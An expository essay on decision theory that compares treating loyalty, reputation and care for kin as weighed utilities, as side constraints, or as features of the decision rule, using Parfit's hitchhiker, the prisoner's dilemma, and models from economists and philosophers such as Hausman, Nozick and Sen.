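# Loyalty, reputation and care for kin in decision theory: considerations to weigh, constraints on choice, or part of the decision rule

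## The question, and two cases that raise it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on its choices. In the standard version, the agent ranks the possible outcomes, estimates how likely each one is under each act, and chooses the act whose outcomes are best on average. Loyal conduct is hard to fit into this account. People keep promises after they have received the benefit, refuse to inform on accomplices, and go without for the sake of their children. Theorists disagree about where such conduct belongs. Some count loyalty among the things an agent weighs, others treat it as a constraint that removes options before the weighing starts, and others look for it in the decision rule, the procedure that turns an agent's values and beliefs into a choice.

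### The traveller in the desert

An example called Parfit's hitchhiker recurs throughout the debate. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers to take him to town if he will pay her when they get there. She cannot enforce the deal, but she is a good judge of people and will take him only if she predicts that he will pay. Once he is in town, he is safe and would gain nothing by paying.

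In the original version of the case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), nobody is dying. The narrator's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver there, a stranger, a large reward for a ride home. Whenever he lies, a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He therefore knows he would break the promise, the stranger can tell, and the narrator spends the night in the desert.

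He would be much better off if he could decide to keep his word, but Parfit argues that he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he could sincerely decide to keep it, he would not be the kind of person the example describes.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) raised the stakes and added numbers. The fee is $1,000, death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally accurate about honest travellers, a traveller who would pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, an average loss of $10,990. One who would not pay has a 99% chance of dying, an average loss of $990,000.

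Another variant, in the online essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, replaces the driver with Omega, a perfect predictor who wants one cent and never speaks to the traveller. The traveller therefore makes no promise, so if he pays Omega, he is not keeping his word to anyone.

Suppose the traveller pays. According to the weighing view, he values keeping faith more than the $1,000. According to the constraint view, he is barred from cheating his rescuer, so he never weighs the money he would save. According to the decision-rule view, he may care only about himself, but his decision rule still recommends paying because it takes account of the link between his choice in town and the driver's prediction in the desert. This link is acausal: the rescue depended on an accurate prediction of the payment, but the payment did not cause the rescue.

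### The two accomplices

In the other case, police hold two accomplices in separate rooms. Each can stay silent or betray the other, and neither can find out what the other is doing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain to the accomplice whose choices label the rows, and the second is his partner's gain.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
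| **Betray** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two accomplices each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. If his partner stays silent, an accomplice gets 5 by betraying and 3 by staying silent. If his partner betrays, he gets 1 by betraying and 0 by staying silent. Betraying gets him more either way, so decision theorists say that it dominates silence. His partner can reason the same way, so both betray and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by staying silent.

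The numbers in the table measure only each man's own gain, for instance in years of freedom. They leave out how much an accomplice would hate to be a traitor. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* concedes that real people in this position do not intuitively see the payoffs as printed, because they care about the other person and do not want to be a backstabber. One can correct the numbers to include that feeling, or leave them alone and explain the accomplice's silence some other way. Much of the dispute between the weighing view and its rivals is about which response is right.

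### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent prefers them. It need not measure self-interest. If a mother would rather her child recover than recover herself, her utility function assigns a higher number to the child's recovery.

Theorists use lotteries to show how far apart two outcomes are, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In principle, the same method would measure how strong the traveller's distaste for cheating is, and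 the weighing view needs such a measurement. In this debate, a weight is a finite amount, so strong enough considerations on the other side can outweigh it.

Expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of choosing whether to live on a boat for a year. She gives the year a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if not, both equally likely, and staying at home a utility of 100. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go.

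To find out an agent's utilities, many economists rely on revealed preference, which means inferring the agent's preferences from its choices. On a strict reading, to prefer paying is just to be disposed to pay, so a traveller who hands over the money must prefer paying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice and is distinct from it. The weighing view is close to trivial on the economists' reading, but on the philosophers' reading it is a claim about what goes on in the traveller's mind, and it could be false.

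### Causal and evidential decision theory

The boat's seaworthiness does not depend on whether Thoma decides to live on it. The accomplices are in a different position if they think alike, because each man's choice is then a clue to the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a general formula that covers both situations:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

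Here A is an act, each S is a possible state of the world, and the sum is over all states. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about how to interpret "P(S if A)", the probability of S if one performs A.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each option by the outcomes it should expect given that it has chosen that option. Suppose an accomplice thinks there is a 90% chance that his partner will make the same choice he does. Silence then has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and betrayal has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so he stays silent. With these payoffs, he stays silent whenever he thinks the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%.

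Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an option by what choosing it would bring about. The partner is in another room, and nothing the accomplice does will affect the partner's choice. Let q be the probability that the partner stays silent. Silence is worth 3q, and betrayal is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Betrayal is therefore worth 1 + q more, however alike the two men are. Causal theorists grant that the accomplice's silence would be evidence that the partner is silent too. They deny that this is a reason to stay silent, because they think a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them.

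Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the evidential theorist will not pay the driver. A causal agent in town refuses because paying cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent refuses because he already knows he is in town, so learning that he had paid would tell him only that he was $1,000 poorer. Both know in the desert how they will reason in town, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them both behind. So although evidential theory can give a pair of similar accomplices a reason to stay silent without any appeal to loyalty, a defender of the decision-rule view needs more than evidential theory to get the traveller rescued.

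### Limits from outside, and limits an agent sets for itself

Thoma lays out a decision as a table, with a row for each act the agent could take and a column for each state of the world outside the agent's control. Facts about the world limit which acts get a row. The traveller can't pay if every cash machine in town is broken, and he can't deceive the driver if his face gives him away, so in those cases the table leaves those acts out. Such limits apply under any theory of choice and have nothing to do with loyalty.

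An agent can also limit itself. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), a paper on choice by agents who are unsure of their own place in the world, lists several ways. The agent can leave money in escrow, make a public commitment, or have itself tied to a mast, as Ulysses did to get past the sirens. It can rewire its motives if it has access to them, or decide that it wants to be a consistent person and make the effort.

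These devices work differently. Ulysses chose the ropes, but once tied he could not leave, so his staying on course shows nothing about his character. A public commitment leaves agents free to back out but makes doing so worse for them, so even an agent who only weighs considerations can respond to it. The traveller who has merely resolved to pay could still walk past the cash machine and keep his $1,000. The constraint view concerns this last case, in which the agent could physically take the option but declines to consider it.

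### Two kinds of consistency

Dynamic consistency is an agent's tendency to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Before he sails, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then go home to Ithaca. He predicts that if he hears them unbound he will stay on their island for good, so he accepts the ropes and the humiliation. Without ropes he would be dynamically inconsistent. A traveller is also dynamically inconsistent if he judges in the desert that the best plan is to ride to town and pay $1,000, but keeps the money once he arrives. The song changes what Ulysses wants, whereas the traveller wants his life and his $1,000 throughout. The only change by the time he reaches town is that his life is no longer at risk.

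A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not, by the procedure's own standard, replace it with another. Dynamic consistency cannot separate the three views, because a strong enough attachment to honesty, a ban on cheating and a different decision rule would each get the traveller to the cash machine as planned. Choosing among them requires comparing the procedures themselves, and reflective consistency is one standard for doing that. Whether it is a good standard is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory "to endorse its own use", while Parfit thinks a theory of rationality can imply that people should acquire a disposition it counts as irrational without failing in its own terms.

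### Loyalty, kin and reputation

People make sacrifices for others from several motives, and a theory need not treat them all alike. Reputation is the easiest to account for. In a set of replies to critics, Parfit (2017) imagines an egoist whose maxim is "do whatever is best for me" and who keeps his promises and pays his debts to preserve his good name. His conduct helps to cause his future reward, so causal decision theory accounts for him without amendment. The desert case poses a problem only because it excludes this motive. If the driver had many friends in the traveller's home town, paying her might well be worth $1,000 to the traveller.

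Care for kin is concern for a particular person's welfare, and it requires no promise or predictor. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that someone can be purely self-interested without being purely selfish, since much of his happiness may come from the happiness of those he loves. He added that his interests and theirs sometimes conflict, and a parent who then puts the child first has gone beyond self-interest. Even then, the child's welfare is an outcome that a utility function could rank.

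People can stay loyal to a promise or a partner even when nobody is watching and they have little affection for the person who benefits. The traveller may pay his driver even if he finds her insufferable. A theorist could consistently put a child's welfare in the utility function, treat reputation as a means to other things, and hold that betraying an accomplice is simply ruled out, so an argument that works for parents may not hold for accomplices.

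### Describing choice and prescribing it

Thoma distinguishes between using decision theory to guide one's own decisions, to judge whether somebody acted rationally, and to explain or predict what people do. These uses are easy to separate, because a person can choose rationally without calculating anything, and a theory that is right about what makes a choice rational can be a poor guide for people who calculate badly.

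The same distinction applies to claims about loyalty. Experiments can count against the psychological claim that accomplices keep quiet because they dislike betraying friends. But the claim that a rational accomplice would keep quiet is about what people should do, and finding that most people talk would not refute it. People arguing about loyalty do not always keep the two apart. In the comments on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a defender of standard theory who wrote as Perplexed first maintained that all of morality is in the utility function, where revealed-preference experiments can measure it. When others asked for evidence that people have utility functions at all, he replied that the theory was about rational decision making, not human decision making. He may be right on both counts, but if the theory is not about how humans decide, he can no longer use the experiments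 to support it.

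## The case for weighing everything in one utility function

Perplexed bluntly defended the weighing view when commenting in 2010 on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay by SilasBarta on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. SilasBarta had suggested that natural selection gave people an unusual way of choosing, which leads them to pay the driver even when paying gains them nothing. Perplexed thought ordinary decision theory could already explain the payment, provided the theorist filled in the traveller's utility function properly.

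In Perplexed's account of the desert, the traveller promises to pay. The driver judges faces well but can't read minds, and she takes him because she sees few signs that he is lying. In town the traveller pays because he ranks breaking his promise as worse than losing the money. Perplexed attributed this ranking to an "honor module", a built-in aversion to breaking promises. He supposed that natural selection had tuned this aversion, along with people's tell-tale body language and their skill at reading such signs, so that average people would do well in their dealings with one another.

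With the honor module in place, causal decision theory also takes into account that refusing to pay would make the traveller a promise-breaker. If he minds that more than losing $1,000, the theory recommends paying. His scruples cost him money in town, but he has good reason to be glad of them, because without them the driver would probably have left him behind.

Perplexed handled the other cases the same way. Parents include their children's welfare in their own utility functions. The accomplices' printed payoffs are wrong because they omit "a hefty penalty for being a rat".

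### One decision, one ranking

SilasBarta replied that the accomplices might accept the stated payoffs and still keep silent, because they choose by a different rule. Perplexed admitted that the idea was tempting, since loyalty and a light sentence seem hard to compare, but he had a stronger intuition against it: "It is one decision, you idiot!" The accomplice will either talk or keep quiet. If loyalty favours one and freedom the other, the accomplice has to decide how much freedom makes up for a betrayal, and any way of deciding that puts the two on a common scale.

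Perplexed added that nobody can choose consistently without comparing the options on a single scale. Suppose an accomplice would refuse to talk in exchange for two years of freedom but would talk in exchange for ten. The minimum he would accept lies somewhere in between. If he refuses ten years on Monday and accepts two on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, no single ranking fits both choices, and it is hard to see what he is trying to achieve.

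Another commenter, pjeby, objected that people mostly don't maximise anything. Instead, they keep things such as their feelings within tolerable limits and stop to think only when something falls outside them. pjeby added that people have no settled ranking of many of their options, so a theorist who puts everything on one scale invents rankings they don't have. Perplexed replied that the ranking need only be complete at the moment of choosing, and granted that utility maximisation is an approximation that improves as people put more effort into a decision. This reply is fair for an accomplice who has all night in a cell to decide whether to inform, but weaker for someone who never thinks of informing as an option.

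### Promises as finite costs

A third commenter thought that most people who refuse to break promises seemed to be accepting a constraint, which he or she called a "side constraint", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term. Perplexed disagreed. He had rarely met anyone who would not break a promise if the stakes were high enough, and he concluded that breaking one has a finite disutility.

Suppose the traveller reaches town and learns that his daughter needs an operation costing exactly $1,000. Many honourable people would pay the surgeon and apologise to the driver. On the weighing view, this choice makes sense because the operation matters more than the promise. A constraint theorist can allow exceptions for emergencies, but then has to say how grave an emergency must be, which is hard to do without weighing something.

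Perplexed also disliked having both utilities and constraints in the theory, where he thought one kind of entity would do. He asked how anyone would discover a person's constraints, and doubted that anyone could construct a "revealed constraint" method to go with revealed preference.

Raising the driver's fee shows the difficulty. A traveller who pays $5,000 but walks away at $6,000 has an aversion to cheating worth between $5,000 and $6,000 to him. A traveller with an absolute rule against cheating would pay every fee he could afford, and so would one whose aversion was very large but finite. No series of offers could prove whether such a traveller had a constraint, so Perplexed's challenge gives a reason to prefer the simpler theory without showing that constraints don't exist.

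Perplexed also proposed a way to tell motives apart. The value of a promise is the difference between what a traveller gives a driver to whom he made a promise and what he gives a driver he merely likes. SilasBarta objected that nobody promises anything in his own version of the case, which involves Omega. He said that a theorist who adds a new value for each awkward case will end up with a traveller who cares about keeping a promise that nobody received. Perplexed called this version totally unrealistic and refused to consider it. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain how people came to be honest, since people usually make their promises aloud. But it doesn't help if the aim is a theory that gives the right answer in every case, and it doesn't answer the broader charge that a theorist can make a utility function fit any behaviour.

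### Moral motives among the others

Phil Goetz makes a similar argument in another LessWrong essay, *Morality is not about willpower*. He thinks moral motives enter a decision in the same way as a taste in food or art. He rejects the view that people have selfish desires and need willpower to obey a moral code that opposes them. His main evidence is that moral, aesthetic and sensual preferences do not reliably override one another, which is what one would expect if people add them all up.

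He also reports that he has sometimes decided his scruples were holding him back and resolved to behave less ethically. He usually failed, and succeeding took a lot of rationalising and willpower. He asks why it takes more willpower to be bad if willpower is what keeps people good.

A reader of Goetz's essay replied that they agonise over whether to pay for an expensive album or download it illegally. About half the time they download it and feel bad, and about half the time they pay and don't enjoy doing so. The reader asked what they are using when they pay, if not willpower. Goetz had written in the essay that someone who struggles between the selfish thing and the right thing wants both about equally. If so, we would expect a roughly even split.

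Goetz does not think it would matter much if separate neural systems handled moral values. Separate systems also handle images and sounds, and nobody concludes that people need a separate utility function for each. He says that having two utility functions is like having none, because they do not give a single ordering of the outcomes.

Goetz moves too quickly from "neither always wins" to simple addition. Loyalty might instead multiply the importance of a friend's welfare, or matter only when the friend has been loyal too. But the weighing view requires only that the considerations end up in one ranking, whether or not they are added. Goetz's evidence for a single ranking is mostly introspection, so it supports the view modestly.

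His most useful point is that people can have preferences about what they themselves do. Someone who wants to help an old lady across the street does not get what she wants by hiring boy scouts to do it more cheaply. Similarly, an accomplice who hates the idea of being a traitor might refuse to betray his partner even if doing so would stop two other people from betraying theirs. A utility function can represent this refusal without a separate constraint by ranking "I betray one man" below "two strangers betray their partners".

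### Why utility need not mean self-interest

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman has a detailed answer to the many people who take "utility" to mean personal benefit, and who therefore think the weighing view makes loyal people secretly selfish. His *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) argued that economists should use a single conception of preference. The economist Amartya Sen, with whom he was disagreeing, wanted several and held that people can act from commitment against their own preferences. In a 2012 book, Hausman defined preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they take into account everything a person considers relevant to a choice, which can include loyalty.

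In this definition, an evaluation is a ranking that influences choice. It is comparative because it ranks at least two things against each other, unlike a desire, which can be for a single thing, such as a drink. It is subjective because it concerns the options as the agent understands them. It is total because it covers everything that affects the choice except the agent's beliefs and the external limits on what he can do.

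For Hausman, the traveller prefers to pay the driver once the debt is counted. Keeping the $1,000 comes first only in a partial ranking, such as one by his own comfort. In everyday speech, by contrast, preferences compete with duties, and the traveller might say that he would prefer to keep the money but owes it to the driver. A preference in Hausman's sense need not follow a person's interests. His example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win back the Senate although she is rightly convinced that the result will not benefit her. Her utility is not a reward she receives if they win.

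*Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (Lehtinen 2013), a review of Hausman's book, goes through Hausman's reasons for defining preferences to include every consideration that bears on a choice. The definition matches what economists do, comes close to ordinary usage, and separates what a preference is from what it depends on. Lehtinen gives more weight to another of Hausman's reasons, which concerns prediction. Game theorists predict what people will do from their preferences and beliefs, and they can't if some commitment outside both might overturn the result.

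The accomplices' table is therefore what game theorists call a game form. It lists what each man gains from each pair of choices but not how the men rank the results, so it is not yet a game. Two devoted friends who both keep silent may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each may prefer shared silence to going free at the other's expense.

Lehtinen replies that beliefs and preferences alone do not determine choices in a game. Game theorists also need a solution concept, a rule for working out what players with given preferences and beliefs will do. A theorist could build commitment into that rule, where it would help determine choice without being a preference. Lehtinen himself favours putting every motive into the payoffs, and notes that commitment would be very hard to formalise as a solution concept. His point still weakens the argument from prediction, which shows that loyalty must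 appear somewhere in the model but not that it must be among the preferences.

Erik Angner, one of two later critics Hausman answered in 2023, had objected that nobody carries out the enormous calculation that a total evaluation seems to require. Hausman replied that "total" is the opposite of "partial", so a total ranking can still be careless. People may form it on a whim and abandon it on reflection. Economists assume that rankings are complete and consistent as an idealisation, and they don't need to explain how people arrive at them. So the traveller's honour only has to affect how he ranks paying and leaving. He doesn't have to work out at the cash machine what it is worth.

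Thoma defends a version of revealed preference that equates preferring an option with being disposed to choose it. Hausman objects with a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent eats at the Bella Napoli because he likes it better than the Vesuvio. Tony likes the Vesuvio better but eats at the Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes the Vesuvio is closed. The two men make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Thoma replies by describing the options as each man sees them, so that the Vesuvio was never one of Tony's options. Hausman says this brings mental states back into the account, because an observer cannot tell from Tony's behaviour which options he thinks he has.

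He adds that people have preferences among results they cannot choose. An accomplice picks only the row of the table and his partner picks the column, but game theorists need to know how the accomplice ranks all four cells.

Hausman and Perplexed therefore agree that every motive belongs in one ranking but disagree about how to discover it. Perplexed expected to infer it from people's choices. By Hausman's argument, an observer who sees the traveller pay must also know the traveller's beliefs to infer his ranking, because he may be paying out of honour or because he wrongly thinks the driver's friends are watching.

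Hausman calls his claim a modelling choice that serves economists well for prediction and explanation but would be a very poor way to understand how people deliberate. So he can answer the charge of selfishness, but he gives little support to the psychological claim that loyal people weigh their loyalty against what they would gain by betrayal.

### What the accomplices might be weighing

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews many of the utility functions economists have written for people who care about more than their own gain. The simplest, from John Ledyard, adds a fraction *w* of the other person's payoff to one's own. In another, from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people lose utility from inequality, *a* units for each unit by which the other person is ahead and *b* units for each unit by which they are ahead themselves. Perplexed's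 penalty for being a rat subtracts a fixed amount *c* from the accomplice's utility whenever he betrays.

The table gives the utility of an accomplice with each of these concerns.

| What he cares about | Silent, partner silent | Betrays, partner silent | Silent, partner betrays | Betrays, partner betrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only his own gain | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Partner's gain, with weight w | 3 + 3w | 5 | 5w | 1 + w |
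| Inequality | 3 | 5 − 5b | −5a | 1 |
| Not being a traitor, at cost c | 3 | 5 − c | 0 | 1 − c |

An accomplice who cares about his partner gives his partner's years of freedom a weight of w relative to his own. If his partner stays silent, he does better by staying silent too only when 3 + 3w is more than 5. That requires w to be above 2/3, because he gives up two years of his own freedom to give his partner three. If his partner betrays him, a weight above 1/4 is enough, because he gives up one year and his partner gains four. With w at 1/2, he would betray a partner who stayed silent and protect one who betrayed him, which may be kind but isn't what people mean by loyalty.

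David Levine's model, which Capraro and colleagues also describe, avoids this by making the weight depend on how much the other person cares in return. In one version, the weight is the average of the two men's concern for each other. An accomplice with a concern of 0.8 stays silent if his partner feels the same, because the weight is then 0.8. If the partner is spiteful, with a concern of −0.4, the weight falls to 0.2 and the accomplice talks whatever the partner does.

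Someone who dislikes inequality also treats loyal and disloyal partners differently. He stays silent with a silent partner if b is above 2/5, but he always talks if his partner talks, since staying silent would leave him with nothing and his partner with 5. If b is above 2/5 for both men, each wants to do what the other does, so they may both stay silent or both talk, depending on whether each trusts the other to stay silent.

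If his partner stays silent, an accomplice will also stay silent when the fixed cost c is above 2. If his partner betrays him, he will stay silent when c is above 1. When he is unsure what his partner will do, betrayal gains him 1 + q on average, as shown earlier, where q is the probability that the partner stays silent, so he will stay silent if c is above 1 + q.

But he may mind betraying only a loyal partner. He then loses c only if his partner stayed silent, so c has to be above 1 + 1/q for him to stay silent too. If he is 90% sure of his partner, c has to be above about 2.1, and if he is 50% sure, it has to be above 3. A utility function can therefore represent loyalty that weakens as trust does, and the agent needs no separate rule about when to stop being loyal.

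The weight on a partner's gain and the dislike of inequality depend only on who gets what, whereas a cost attached to betrayal depends on what the accomplice does. If a guard finds an incriminating letter, the partner may serve the same sentence as if his friend had talked, but nobody has betrayed him. Capraro and colleagues argue from experiments that utility functions based only on payoffs cannot explain everything people do. They do not see this as a fault in expected utility maximisation, and they suggest modelling people as having preferences for doing what they think is right.

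### Personal and social norms

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, set out several ways to write such preferences down. They distinguish a personal norm, which is what someone thinks is right, from two kinds of social norm: what other people approve of, and what other people actually do. Their own proposal is

U(act) = v(payoff) + μ × P(act)

Here v is the value the agent puts on the payoff, P is how right he personally thinks the act is, and μ is how much he cares about doing what he thinks is right. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber had earlier proposed a similar formula that used, instead of P, a measure of how appropriate society finds the act.

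Suppose an accomplice rates silence at +1 and betrayal at −1 and values the payoffs as printed. If his partner stays silent, he will too when 3 + μ is more than 5 − μ, that is, when μ is above 1. In this simple case, the norm has the same effect as subtracting 2μ from his payoff for betrayal.

The two kinds of norm can conflict. The accomplice may think that informing is contemptible while respectable people think he ought to help the police. If he also cares about their standard, and it is the exact reverse of his own, he will stay silent only if his concern for his own exceeds his concern for theirs by more than 1. Capraro and Perc favour the personal norm because it explains behaviour in a wider range of games, though they think a model with both might predict better in some settings.

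They also explain how to estimate the formula. Researchers ask people how right they think each act is, then use a regression to test how well the ratings and the payoffs predict what people do. The coefficient on the ratings estimates the average μ. This partly answers SilasBarta's complaint about inventing values to fit each choice, because the researcher measures the moral judgement separately from the choice. The formula can also fail the test, since the ratings might predict nothing. But the estimate is an average, so it doesn't show what went through any one person's mind.

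### Caring how one is seen

People also care about what others think of them. The economists James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009) modelled this for the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another who has no say. If x is the share that the dictator keeps, his utility is

U = f(x, m) + t × g(x − 1/2)

The first part, f, rises with his money and his social image, m, which depends on how fair the audience thinks he is. The second part is his own concern for fairness. The function g is highest when he splits the money evenly, and t is how much he minds departing from an even split. A dictator may therefore share because he cares about fairness or because he wants to look fair. An online textbook chapter, *Reputation*, describes their experiment, in which dictators gave less when the recipient could blame a computer for a low offer.

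Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's model of social image, which Capraro and colleagues also review, multiplies the value of looking generous by how visible the act is. In the accomplices' table, suppose being known as a traitor lowers an accomplice's payoff by 8 units, and there is a probability p that people find out who talked. If his partner stays silent, betrayal gains him 2 units but loses him 8p on average, so he keeps quiet if p is above 1/4. If nobody can find out, concern for his reputation gives him no reason to stay silent.

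### Reputation as a future consequence

Even someone who doesn't care about being admired may want a good reputation for its later benefits, as Parfit's egoist did. The utility function needs no new term to account for this.

Suppose the two men work together indefinitely and face the same choice after every job. Each keeps silent until one of them betrays the other, and from then on both always betray. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let the discount factor δ be what a unit of gain in the next round is worth now. It is below 1 if the men are impatient or if the partnership might end.

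If both men always keep silent, each gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A man who betrays gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Silence is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. If δ is 0.8, silence is worth 15 and betrayal 9. If δ is 0.3, silence is worth about 4.3 and betrayal about 5.4. A high discount factor can sustain silence but does not guarantee it, because two men who each expect the other to betray in every round will both betray, however patient they are.

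Because all considerations share one scale, a weak scruple and a weak concern for the future can together keep someone loyal when neither would be enough alone. Suppose an accomplice loses 1 unit of utility if he betrays a loyal partner but has no qualms about retaliating. In a single encounter, that loss is too small to stop him from betraying. In the repeated game, it lowers the discount factor he needs to stay loyal from 1/2 to 1/3. The weighing view handles such mixed motives more easily than a theory that treats loyalty and self-interest separately.

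The same approach works when he has a new partner for each job. Suppose later partners betray him only if they hear that he has betrayed someone, and that word gets out with probability d. Betrayal still gains him 2 now, but he loses 2 in each later round only if people hear about it. He keeps silent if δ is at least 1/(1 + d). This minimum is 1/2, as before, when word always gets out, 2/3 when it gets out half the time, and about 0.91 when it gets out one time in ten. As d approaches zero, the minimum approaches 1, so he would have to care about the distant future as much as the present.

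### The last encounter

Reputation gives an accomplice no reason to keep silent if nobody will ever find out or if there is no next round. If both men can foresee which round will be the last, they will both betray in it whatever has happened before, so they have nothing to lose by betraying in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

The traveller need never see the driver again. Goetz saw the general problem with relying on penalties. People who were moral only because they feared social penalties, he wrote, would have "morals that vanish when no one is looking", and normal people's morals are not like that.

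A weighing theorist therefore has to find something that still matters to the traveller when nobody is watching. He may care about the driver's welfare, hate breaking his word, or think it wrong to cheat someone who saved his life. Any of these motives will make him pay if it is strong enough, and a driver who can read faces will see how strong it is.

But suppose the traveller has no such concern. On the weighing view, he is right to keep the money once he is in town, and the driver, who can tell that he would, leaves him in the desert. Perplexed accepted this result and saw no paradox in it. He retold the story with a robot that needs its battery charged. A motorist stops, looks up the model, learns that it doesn't return favours and drives on. Perplexed did not blame the robot's choices, but said that perhaps its designer should have built in reciprocity and would do so next time.

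## The case for constraints on choice

The designer of Perplexed's robot could have given it a dislike of cheating strong enough to outweigh what it would lose by returning a favour. The robot could instead remove cheating from its options before comparing the rest. Defenders of the constraint view think some human loyalties work, or should work, in this second way.

### Deleting options before comparing them

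The procedure has two steps:

1. Remove every option that breaks one of the agent's constraints.
2. Choose whichever remaining option has the highest expected utility.

An accomplice with a constraint against betraying his partner can't choose the bottom row of the table. He must stay silent, and he gets 3 or 0 depending on what his partner does.

If the police raise the payoff for betraying a silent partner from 5 to 500, he still stays silent, because the new number is in a row he has already deleted. Another accomplice gives his aversion to betrayal a weight of 10 and is 90% sure that his partner will stay silent. If the payoff is X, betrayal gains him 0.9X − 2.6 on average before he subtracts the 10, which is 1.9 when X is 5 and 447.4 when X is 500. He talks once X is above 14. A stronger aversion would raise that threshold, but a high enough payoff can outweigh any finite aversion.

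In this example the constraint leaves only one option, so the second step is trivial. Suppose the police also let each man confess to his own part without naming anyone, and that this gets him 4 whatever his partner does. The constraint permits this, and he does it because 4 is more than he can get by staying silent. Someone with a constraint can still be as selfish as anyone else in choosing among the options it permits.

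The same procedure gets the traveller a ride to town, even if the traveller doesn't value honesty and evaluates the remaining options in the usual way. But the procedure doesn't specify which options to delete, or give a reason to delete one that would turn out better than the rest.

### Why a constraint is not a goal

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people should pursue their goals only in ways that do not violate others' rights. He called these rights side constraints because they limit action without being goals themselves.

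LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, a summary of the book, contrasts treating rights as constraints with what Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights, which aims to minimise total rights violations, weighted by seriousness. Someone with that aim would knowingly punish an innocent person to calm a mob that was about to violate more rights. Lecture notes from Pomona College use a similar case, in which a sheriff can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. According to the notes, a utilitarian might still object to the execution because of its further consequences. On Nozick's view, the sheriff doesn't need to calculate those consequences, because the innocent person's right rules out the execution even if it would save ten lives and have no other effects.

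The same reasoning applies to an accomplice who could prevent two other betrayals by informing on his partner. If his goal is to minimise betrayals, he should inform, but a constraint against betraying his partner forbids it.

Goetz's reply, that people can care especially about what they themselves do, covers this case but not a slight variation. Suppose the accomplice knows that unless he informs on one partner today, he will crack next month and inform on two. To commit as few betrayals as possible, he should inform today. The constraint forbids this because it applies to his present choice, not to his total number of betrayals. Nozick foresaw that someone might rewrite a constraint as a goal by giving infinite weight to the agent's own violations, and he dismissed the move as gimmicky.

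Nozick also asked whether it was irrational to accept a constraint instead of trying to minimise violations of it. He answered that people are separate. Someone who gives up a pleasure now for a greater benefit later receives the benefit himself, but a man whom the sheriff executes for the sake of the town gets nothing in return. Nozick wrote that "his is the only life he has", and that talk of an overall social good hides this.

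This argument supports some loyalties better than others. Nozick was concerned with force, theft, fraud and broken contracts, and a traveller who gets a ride by making a false promise fits that list well enough. But one burglar has no obvious right to another's silence. A defender of loyalty can follow Nozick in treating it as a constraint, but needs a separate reason to apply that constraint to accomplices, perhaps that an informer uses his friend's trust to shorten his own sentence.

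Nozick also thought that consent removes the objection to crossing a boundary. If the partner tells the accomplice to take the deal, a constraint that exists for the partner's sake no longer applies. But an accomplice who simply hates the idea of being an informer may still hate it after the partner consents.

### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen instead attacked the assumption that people always pursue their own interests. He observed that the claims of families, friends, communities and classes lie between the claims of oneself and those of everyone. He also complained that economists could define preference so that any consistent person, even a "raving altruist", would appear to be maximising his own utility.

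Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others can affect what people do, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's situation directly affects one's own welfare, as when someone feels sick on learning that others are being tortured. Commitment can move people to act even when others' situation doesn't make them feel worse. An example is someone who isn't upset by news of the torture but thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

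Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains that such an action must help someone else and benefit the agent, and that the agent must act for the sake of his or her own benefit. A father who sits up with his sick son only because he would feel wretched in bed is acting from sympathy. If he would sit up even without expecting to feel better, he is acting from commitment.

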